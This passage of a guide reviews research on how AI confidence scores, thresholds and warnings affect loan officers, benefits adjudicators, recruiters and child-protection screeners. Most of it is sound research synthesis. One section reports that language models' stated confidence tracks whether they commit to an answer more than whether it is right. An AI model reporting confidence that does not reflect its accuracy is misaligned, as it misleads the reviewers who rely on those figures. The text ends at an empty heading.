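Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people learn to discount an overconfident model. They asked 126 participants which city a photo showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. Most thought the confidence figures were about right and acted on them. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points in the calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group.

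Experience is a poor guide to whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. If that confidence is 80% on each of 40 files, a reviewer should expect the model to be right on about 32. If it is right on only 28, its true accuracy may be 70%, but a model that is right 80% of the time would still get 28 or fewer right about 9% of the time. Over 400 files, such a model would almost never get as few as 280 right. A single reviewer rarely learns the outcome of 400 files and won't keep a tally, but the office can collect and count the outcomes.

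In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the AI was over- or underconfident, and whether each answer was right. About three-quarters now recognised the mismatch. But participants also trusted the advice less and rejected more of it when it was right, so their results were no better. An office that knows its model shows 80% confidence when it should show 70% should therefore correct the figure instead of adding a warning.

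#### Strong and weak models

Showing confidence can also help with one model and hurt with another. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted pictures with help from one of three classifiers. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one was about as good, and one was better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded by the classifier's confidence in each.

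The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst. The shading made no significant difference with the middle classifier. Unhelpfully, it also made people switch their answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best.

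The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't show whether its low accuracy or its misleading shading caused the harm. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have led people away from a good answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration was the cause, and suggest hiding confidence when the calibration error is high.

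### When the reviewer's own confidence drifts

A loan officer checks a file more carefully when she feels unsure. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's stated confidence can change how sure people feel. In the experiment, 270 people predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, each time stating their own confidence before they saw any advice on that case. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

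During the middle stage, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to 80%. About 70% of this shift remained after the AI was gone. Their accuracy hadn't changed and averaged 64% across the experiment, so most of them had been too confident from the start and were now more so. At first, participants' confidence was weakly correlated with their accuracy, but the correlation disappeared once they had worked with the AI.

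Half the participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Their confidence drifted less toward the AI's, and in the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to it than at the beginning. Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so some of the drift may have come from practice, although practice did not make anyone more accurate.

Drift matters most where an office relies on the reviewer as an independent check. If her confidence follows the model's, she will check most closely the files the model marks as uncertain and approve mistakes the model made with high confidence. The office can counter this by regularly giving her closed files with known answers and telling her how she did. It should also record how sure she is before she sees the model's figure. In the same experiment, people's confidence averaged within 8 points of the AI's for their first answer and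 within 3 points for their final decision, after they had seen the advice.

### Evidence from loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested confidence figures in a loan approval task. They recruited 288 people online, most with little or no experience of lending, and paid a bonus for correct decisions. After eight practice applications, each person approved or rejected eight more. Forty-eight people decided without AI. The other 240 saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%, and most of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

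| Prediction | Confidence | Number of files | Share who followed it, file by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 90.4%, 85.4% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 85.4%, 72.9% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72.1% |

High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would follow the prediction and made the decisions feel easier. But people followed confident predictions almost as readily when the predictions were wrong. Low confidence mostly led them to disregard correct predictions, and it didn't protect them from the one wrong prediction shown with low confidence.

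The choice of files partly explains this result. Cau and Spano deliberately included many errors, so the model was right on only two of the four high-confidence files and three of the four low-confidence ones. Anyone who used the confidence figure as intended would have done badly. The 240 participants made the correct decision 52% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for the model. The model's stated accuracy of 83% was true of its test data but not of these eight files.

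With so few files, one unusual application could shift a whole row of the table, and trained loan officers might have caught more of the errors. The study is still a useful warning to lenders. It also shows that asking officers what they rely on isn't enough, because participants who saw explanations ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as the least important part of the screen.

### Numbers and words

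A language model can express uncertainty in words instead of as a percentage. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

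The phrases appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they acted partly as a general warning, which can do harm when the advice is usually right.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when its introduction was worded in different ways.

| Introduction to the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
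| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Reliance differed by 16 points between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", though few people could say how the two phrases differ. All the shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, so some of that difference may be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Although "I would answer it's" contains no claim of confidence, people treated it like "fairly sure", so a model conveys confidence even when it adds no hedge.

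Percentages are ambiguous too. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels instead of percentages for their puzzles because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium.

A third option is to mark the doubtful parts of the text. The highlighting that reduced overreliance in the trial by Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it less than about a 37% chance of coming next, and pink if the chance was higher but still below about 61%. These percentages apply to the choice of word, so a true statement can get a red mark because several words, such as "large" and "big", would have fit. Participants didn't know this. In a larger comparison of such displays, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found instead that marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. A single mark for the whole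 answer made people less sure of their own final answers. Marks on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, as if they took the marks as a substitute for checking.

None of these experiments compared a number with a phrase for the same level of confidence, so they can't settle which is better. An office can avoid the main weakness of each by using both, for example "Fairly unsure: the model is right in about 6 of 10 claims like this". Software should choose the phrase based on the measured share of correct claims in the office's calibration table, because language models' own hedges matched their accuracy poorly in research cited by Kim and colleagues.

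Another drawback of "I'm not sure" is that if a social worker pastes it into her case notes, the doubt reads as her own. "The model is not sure" still attributes the doubt to the model, though it may lose some of the effect that Kim and colleagues found for first-person wording.

### Confidence in the wrong quantity

A percentage labelled "confidence" may measure something other than the chance of being right. Cau and Spano's low-confidence figures ran from 9% to 43%, but a prediction with two possible outcomes should never have less than a 50% chance of being right, because the model could switch to the other outcome. They calculated their figures from entropy, which measures how evenly a model is split between outcomes. In one simple version of this calculation, a model with a 67% chance of being right gets a confidence of about 9%. A loan officer who sees "9% confident" will assume the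 prediction is almost certainly wrong.

Asking a language model how sure it is may not reveal whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options did this better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting which answers the model would choose to give.

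A model's stated confidence could predict which answers it withholds even if that confidence is a genuine but rough estimate of correctness, because the model may withhold every answer below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern.

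In monitoring, this failure appears as an AUROC close to 0.5 on files with known answers. The average figure may still look fine, particularly if someone has relabelled it. The figures may also bunch together. On one set of questions, a model in Kumaran's study stated 100% confidence more than 98% of the time. Some suppliers give access to the model's probabilities, though many don't. An office with access can test whether the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated figures do and, if so, show them instead.

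### Right on average and wrong for a group

A model's confidence figures can be well calibrated overall but wrong for one group. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 files in which its model estimated, from the applicant's documents, an 80% chance that their income was stable.

| Applicants | Files | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 672 | 84% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 128 | 64% |
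| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The calibration error for all 1,000 files is zero, but an officer who trusts that figure will accept too many wrong statements about self-employed people and doubt too many right ones about everyone else. The lender can see this problem only by calculating the table separately for each group.

If the lender sees ten self-employed applicants a month, the model would get six or fewer right in about one month in eight even if the 80% were accurate, so the lender has to combine many months of results before it can be sure. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the lender checks 20 groups and flags any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it should expect one false alarm. It is better to choose a few groups in advance for which the model is likely to have less information, such as people with irregular incomes, short credit histories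 or documents in another language, and to repeat the check on new files before changing anything.

Once the lender has confirmed the gap, it can show "about 6 in 10" for self-employed applicants. This corrects the figure but doesn't improve the model's assessment of their accounts, so an officer also needs to spend more time on those files.

### When the applicants change

A model's confidence figures are calibrated for the kinds of cases it was tested on. When the questions changed, the calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and the model tended to be overconfident. A lender therefore can't count on the display to show more doubt about unfamiliar kinds of applicants.

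The estimated default risk can also become inaccurate. Suppose a lender has made 500 loans to people with an estimated risk of 6%, so it expects 30 defaults. Then a large local employer closes and 50 borrowers default. Chance alone would almost never produce that many, but on four-year loans the lender might wait years for the full count. It can find out sooner by comparing missed payments in the first three months with those on earlier loans at the same age and the same estimated risk.

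The mix of applications gives an even earlier signal. If the share of applicants with less than a year of credit history rises from 5% to 20%, the lender should recheck the calibration straight away. The figures may still be right after such a change, and they may be wrong even if the mix stays the same. When the employer closes, for example, next week's applicants may have the same incomes and payment histories on paper as last week's. The lender can learn only from outcomes that those facts now predict something different, and it sees outcomes only for the loans it made.

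Benefits offices are in a better position because an adjudicator can take a monthly sample of claims, regardless of what the model recommended, and decide them without it. If the results no longer match the stated confidence, the office should replace the figure with "accuracy not known for recent claims" until it has a new one. This gives the reviewer a reason to check instead of relying on an outdated 90%.

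## Choosing between a full score, bands and a single threshold

A reviewer can give an accurate score too little weight or too much. An office may get better decisions by showing her less detail, such as which of three bands the score falls in, or only whether it is above or below a threshold. Researchers call this coarsening.

Coarse scores are already common in lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored buyers of US home loans, offer lenders software that sorts applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) give this example in *Calibrated Coarsening* and argue that designers often choose cut-offs by rule of thumb. They worked out where a single threshold should go and tested it on loan specialists.

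### How hiding detail can help

Suppose a lender earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it should approve anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. Its model estimates that chance, so a high score is good, unlike a high default risk in the loan file. Because the model has already used everything the officer can see, she would do best to follow it, but she makes her own estimate from the application and averages it with the model's.

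The lender then hides the number and shows only whether it is above 50%. The officer knows that 76% of applicants above the threshold repay and that 30% of those below it do. She now averages her own estimate with whichever of these two figures applies.

| Application | Model's score | Officer's own estimate | Average, with exact score shown | Average, with threshold shown | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
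| A | 90% | 60% | 75%, approve | 68%, approve | Approve |
| B | 56% | 40% | 48%, decline | 58%, approve | Approve |
| C | 20% | 54% | 37%, decline | 42%, decline | Decline |

Only the decision on application B changes. An exact score of 56% is too low to outweigh the officer's doubts, but "above 50%" puts B in the same group as much stronger applications like A, so she approves it. Pooling scores can also correct the opposite mistake. If the score is 46% and her own estimate is 60%, seeing the exact score brings her combined estimate to 53%, and she wrongly approves. Seeing "below 50%" brings it to 45%, and she declines.

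The threshold message makes some decisions worse. If the score is 90% and the officer's own estimate is 20%, seeing the exact score raises her estimate to 55% and she approves, but the threshold message raises it only to 48% and she doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove, under mild assumptions, that if the officer misreads the exact score, a lender that knew her own estimate could always find a threshold for that file that improved on it. In practice a lender has to use one threshold for many files, so it gains only if cases like B outnumber those that pooling makes worse.

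### Where the threshold should go

Let *G* be what the lender gains from a repaid loan, *L* what it loses on a default and *p* the chance of repayment. Approving is worthwhile on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are equal, the break-even point is 50%. The lender in the loan file refuses anyone with a default risk above 8%, so its break-even point is a 92% chance of repayment. That would make sense if it earned $800 on a repaid loan and lost $9,200 on a default.

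The break-even point is where the model's score alone would justify approval. It isn't automatically the best threshold to show an officer, because moving the threshold changes how willing she is to follow the message as well as which applications get a favourable one. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that it is approximately the best threshold under two conditions:

- A small move in the threshold hardly changes when officers follow the message. Someone who follows "above 50%" would nearly always follow "above 52%" too.
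- The applications on which officers follow the message are typical of all applications with similar scores. If officers mostly override it after finding a serious problem, the remaining applications are safer than their scores suggest, and the threshold should be lower.

The closer these conditions are to holding, the closer the break-even point is to the best threshold. The proof also assumes that a higher score never makes an officer less willing to approve, and that results improve as the threshold rises to a single best value and worsen beyond it. If officers have no useful information that the model lacks, the typicality condition holds automatically.

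### The experiment with loan specialists

In October and November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The participants judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. Each version gave the loan amount, the repayments, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. The model had all of these details too.

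After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no AI output, in another they saw the exact score, and in the other three they saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The researchers told the specialists how the model performed and what share of applicants repaid. They also paid them 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal, which made 50% the break-even point.

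| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold beat the exact score by 4 points and having no AI by 6. With it, specialists also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score, taking 42.6 seconds per application. The other two thresholds did about as well as having no AI, so an office that chooses the wrong threshold may gain nothing.

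The size of the benefit is uncertain. Specialists saw different applications in different conditions. After Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for this, the lead over the exact score shrank to 2.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The experiment also used only applications that Home Credit had approved, since only those had known outcomes.

The specialists behaved much like the officer in the example. They gave their own estimates too much weight. The 50% threshold helped mainly by leading them to approve good applicants they would otherwise have refused. They tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and ignore it otherwise.

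Compared with no AI, the 50% threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both groups did about equally well without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong think the men were more willing to rely on the model. Less experienced specialists also gained more.

Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display works. When offered a choice, 69 specialists chose the exact score, 45 chose a threshold and 35 chose no AI. About half of the specialists who had done best with a threshold chose the exact score. Many also wanted a threshold above 50%, perhaps because lenders train them to look for clearly good applicants.

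#### Personalised thresholds

Since people responded so differently, Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to predict the best threshold for each specialist. It kept 55% of them on the 50% threshold, moved 30% to the 70% threshold and moved 15% to the 30% threshold. The predicted gain in accuracy was 2.5 points, but this was based on only ten decisions per person in each condition.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a follow-up trial, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. They planned to recruit 200–300 loan specialists, learn how each one responded to the five conditions, and then randomly assign half of them to personalised thresholds, a quarter to the 50% threshold, and a quarter to one of the displays that had done best on average. The trial was due to end in June 2025, but no results have appeared. The registry still lists it as ongoing, and the newer summary of the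 coarsening paper on Dreyfuss's personal website covers only the first experiment.

Even if the trial succeeds, personalised thresholds could be hard to defend to applicants. Application B, which scored 56%, would appear as "above 50%" to one officer and "below 70%" to another. Both messages are true, but the applicant's chance of a loan could depend on which officer reviewed the file.

### Automating the confident cases

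*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) recommends almost the opposite display. The model would decide the cases on which it is confident, and people would see the exact score when deciding the rest. The figures below come from the August 2026 version of the paper.

They tested the design on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Alongside each statement, they saw a calibrated estimate of the chance that it was true, produced by the language model GPT-4o. Participants could search the web, but the model could not.

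Because the estimates were calibrated, the researchers could compare participants with someone who simply followed the model. If the estimated chance of truth is 24%, for example, answering "false" is right 76% of the time.

| Model's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the model | Participants' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

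Participants did better than the model when its estimate was uncertain, but they would have done better by following it when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response, meaning people moved too little towards the model's estimate. The under-response came almost entirely from overconfidence in their own information, not from distrust of the AI. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

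People also spent about 40% less time when the model was certain that a statement was true than when it was evenly split. Their own judgments were little less reliable as a result.

From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate different designs would be.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model decides below 33% and above 69%; people decide the rest with the exact estimate | 75.1% |
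| Model decides up to 39% and from 68%; people decide the rest without individual estimates | 74.8% |
| People decide everything with the exact estimate | 73.5% |
| Model decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three estimates | 73.2% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |

When every design except full automation was tested on new participants, each result was within 1.6 points of the prediction. Letting the model decide the confident cases improved accuracy, but showing people its estimates on the remaining cases made no measurable difference. When people decided every case, showing them three bands worked about as well as showing the exact estimate.

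#### Why pooling did not help the fact-checkers

If participants see an estimate of 24% for one statement and 81% for another, they are right about the first 73% of the time and the second 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If the screen instead shows the average estimate of 52.5% for both, accuracy falls to about 63%, because participants can no longer tell which statement had the low estimate and which had the high one.

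Accuracy is a convex function of the estimate, so its graph curves upwards at both ends. The average of a convex function's values at two points is at least as high as its value at the average point, so pooling estimates can't improve accuracy. Pooling loses almost no accuracy where the graph is nearly straight. The fact-checkers' graph was close to three straight pieces, which is why three bands worked so well.

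#### A better model

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. They ran no new experiment and assumed that people would respond to a given estimate as before.

### Why the two studies disagree

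The most important difference is what the people knew. The loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so they would have done best to follow it every time, and a threshold made them follow it more often. The fact-checkers could look things up and added most when the model was unsure, and they could benefit from knowing which cases those were.

The studies also make different assumptions about how people read a coarse message. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, the message affects people only through the probability it implies. If applicants scored above 50% repay 76% of the time on average, "above 50%" should have the same effect as "76%". Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this fails when the person and the model rely on much the same information. For example, a loan officer looking at an excellent application can guess that its hidden score is well above 76%. The overlap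 in information was large in the loan experiment, but the fact-checkers' own judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also required a person to make every decision. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, automation would have outperformed the specialists in the loan experiment. Following the model exactly would have been right 82% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the specialists achieved with the best threshold. A lender in that position should ask what the officer's review is for. The review may keep a named person responsible, but a display that works by making the officer follow the model more often doesn't give the applicant an independent second opinion.

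The exact score also had more room for improvement in lending, where it raised the specialists' accuracy by only 2 points over no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised the fact-checkers' predicted accuracy by 6 points. Profession, task and training also differed between the two experiments, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

An office can find out which study its own work resembles by grouping closed cases by score and comparing reviewers' accuracy in each group with the accuracy of following the model. If reviewers do better in the middle range, they probably know something useful, and the screen should show when a score falls in that range, as three bands would but a single threshold would not.

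### What a single threshold hides

Loan officers often have information the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI Man* (2025) examined small-business loans at a financial technology company where officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of the owner. In a field experiment reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

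A single threshold makes it harder for a loan officer to use information the model lacks. Suppose a shop owner has just signed a contract that raises her chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, and the model doesn't know about it. If the break-even point is 50%, the officer should approve her at a model score of 45% and decline her at 15%, but can't tell these cases apart if the interface shows only "below 50%".

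The same problem arises when a file contains a mistake, such as the loan applicant's mistyped income. An officer who sees only "above the limit" can't tell that one payslip could change the result. Bands of "under 5%", "5% to 14%" and "over 14%" would put this applicant, at 9%, in the middle group, which the lender could check more closely.

People with little credit history may be especially likely to need those checks. Ying (2026) notes in *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* that models often struggle to assess students, recent immigrants and others with short financial records, who may be refused for lack of data. With a single threshold, they get the same message as people whose records show repeated missed payments.

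Reviewers may also learn less from categories. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices used a 94% accurate model to practise judging whether white blood cells in images were cancerous, and were then tested without it. Those who had seen the model's original, cautious probabilities became better calibrated, mostly because they made fewer extreme judgments. Those who had seen only its category did not improve, and neither did those who had seen probabilities that correctly reflected its high accuracy. The benefit therefore came from seeing cautious probabilities, not from the extra detail alone. It is unclear whether experienced loan officers would respond the same way.

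### A threshold can look like a decision

The "decline" in the loan file already comes from a single threshold, but it sounds like a decision. The loan specialists saw a more carefully worded message that gave the score as above or below a stated number. They also took that number into account, approving more of the applicants marked "above" when the threshold was 70% than when it was 30%. They approved more of those marked "below" at the higher threshold too, because scoring below 70% is weaker evidence against an applicant than scoring below 30%.

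Reviewers can't make this adjustment if the screen shows only a red or green light. "Estimated default risk is above the lender's 8% limit" is safer than "decline", and leaves the decision field for the officer to fill in. But careful wording won't settle who legally made the decision if officers nearly always follow the message. Band labels need careful wording too. The three-band display in the fact-checking experiment used percentages to avoid the effects of wording, so its results don't show that "red", "amber" and "green" would work equally well.

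### Who chooses the threshold

With an exact score, the officer can decide how much risk is acceptable for each applicant. With a threshold, whoever designs the display makes much of that judgment, which depends on values as well as data. The lender's 8% limit is based only on the $800 it earns on a repaid loan and the $9,200 it loses on a default. If the lender also counted a benefit of $400 to each borrower who repays, *G* would rise to $1,200, and the break-even chance of repayment would fall to 9,200 / 10,400, or about 88.5%. The limit on default risk would then be 11.5%, and the applicant with a 9% risk would be under the limit instead of over it.

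The officer would now see a message in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. The lender should therefore have a named manager approve the threshold and write down which gains and losses it is based on. Officers and auditors should be able to open that explanation from the screen. The lender should also recalculate the threshold when its costs change, because a threshold set for last year's interest rates may no longer be the break-even point.

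## Helping reviewers reject a wrong recommendation

Even a carefully chosen threshold will misclassify some applicants. To catch these errors, an officer needs a reason for doubt that appears more often when the model is wrong than when it is right, and the more accurate the model, the stronger that reason has to be.

### How strong a reason has to be

Let *p* be the share of files in which the model is right. Suppose an officer finds a certain reason for doubt in a fraction *w* of the files the model gets wrong and a fraction *r* of those it gets right. If she overrides the model whenever she finds it, she corrects more mistakes than she creates when

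(1 − *p*)*w* > *pr*, which means *w* / *r* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the model is right in 80% of files, the reason has to be more than four times as common in the files it gets wrong as in those it gets right. At 95%, the reason has to be more than 19 times as common.

In the office with a hundred loan files, officers overrode 30% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones, a ratio of only 2. The general warning made them override more of both, and the ratio stayed at 2.

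A payslip that contradicts the stated income is a much better reason to reject the recommendation. If officers find one in 40% of the files the model gets wrong and 2% of those it gets right, the ratio is 20. In 100 files, acting on these contradictions would correct eight mistakes and create one or two. A vague impression that the applicant seems reliable might have a ratio of 1.5, and an officer who acted on it would usually override a correct recommendation.

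### Shortlists that mirrored the model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a task in which people had almost no such reasons. They recruited 528 people in the US online and asked them to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each screen showed a job description and five CVs. Two belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the group. A separate panel had rated these four work histories as about equally good. The fifth man's experience was in a different occupation.

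Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five candidates before the CVs disappeared. They did this once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations. Some recommendations treated the races equally. Moderately biased ones favoured one race at rates found in tests of three real language models. Severely biased ones picked both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table shows the results for well-paid occupations.

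| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26% | 25% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for these jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

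The experiment doesn't measure an overreliance rate, because no single shortlist was wrong. The four qualified men were about equally good, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker and following it didn't disadvantage the employer. The harm appears only across many shortlists, and each participant saw just one moderately and one severely biased set of recommendations. Participants also had little time. The researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 screens on which participants chose the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended.

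### A warning about discrimination

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals resist a model they know is biased. The study, run at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, included 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 "applicants" from the general population, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. They also received a small sum that tripled, and chose how much to send back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality.

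Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that the model took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight the model gave to each characteristic.

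The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, they preferred men and discriminated against Italians.

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a model's advice, rather than automation bias. A model's weak influence on each choice was still enough to reverse the average preference between men and women.

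#### What the warning could not do

The warning may have reduced how often professionals followed the generic model, but the study can't show this because everyone who used that model saw the warning. They also had a financial reason to use a discriminatory grade if they thought gender predicted performance. Still, a lender or employer can't assume that telling staff about discrimination will stop it.

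The wording also left the professionals with a difficult calculation. This is the example screen that the researchers published:

| Characteristic | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, + + | Female, − − |
| Age | 18–34, + | 35–54, = |
| Nationality | German, + | Italian, − |
| Education | Middle, = | Low, = |
| Income | High, + + | High, + + |
| Interview | Low, − | Low, − |
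| Overall grade | + | − |

If each plus adds one point and each minus subtracts one, A leads by seven points. Gender accounts for four of these and nationality for two, so without them A leads by one point, for being younger. This simple count may not match the model's formula, but it shows what a useful warning would contain. "Without gender and nationality, these applicants are almost tied" helps a recruiter correct the grade in front of her, which a general warning like "This model may discriminate" does not. Leaving both characteristics out of the model would be better still, because she wouldn't have to correct for them.

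In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions turned out well, neither of which a warning would provide.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best field evidence on catching errors comes from child protection rather than credit, benefits or hiring. As in a benefits office, public employees there combine records with what someone has just told them.

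When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help with this decision when the law doesn't require an investigation. The tool uses administrative records to estimate the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

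*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the tool's first 17 months. The tool then also estimated the chance of another report about the child. The screen showed the highest estimate for any child in the family as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

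During this period, a software fault sent wrong inputs to the model because some database queries returned zero when they should have found something in the family's history. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had done.

| Cases | Share the screeners sent for investigation |
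|---|---|
| All cases with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Cases with the label only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners were particularly good at catching scores that were too low. When a case should have had the "mandatory" label, they were about equally likely to investigate it regardless of what the screen showed. Later outcomes also supported their choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

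They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that should not have had the label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all cases with the label. They showed no clear sign of discounting inflated scores that were below the highest ones.

"Error" here means that the screen did not show the score the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction, so the study doesn't show how often screeners catch the model's ordinary mistakes. The screeners also may not have noticed anything odd about the scores. A screener who hears that a child has been left alone for two days can send an investigator without wondering why the score is low.

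De-Arteaga and colleagues credit two features of the workplace. Screeners could open the original records, which had the correct history even when the model had received zeros, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. New staff who start with the score may not learn to do this.

The researchers are less sure about the effect of showing only a score. If the screen had listed the inputs, screeners might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

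### A trial that counted injuries

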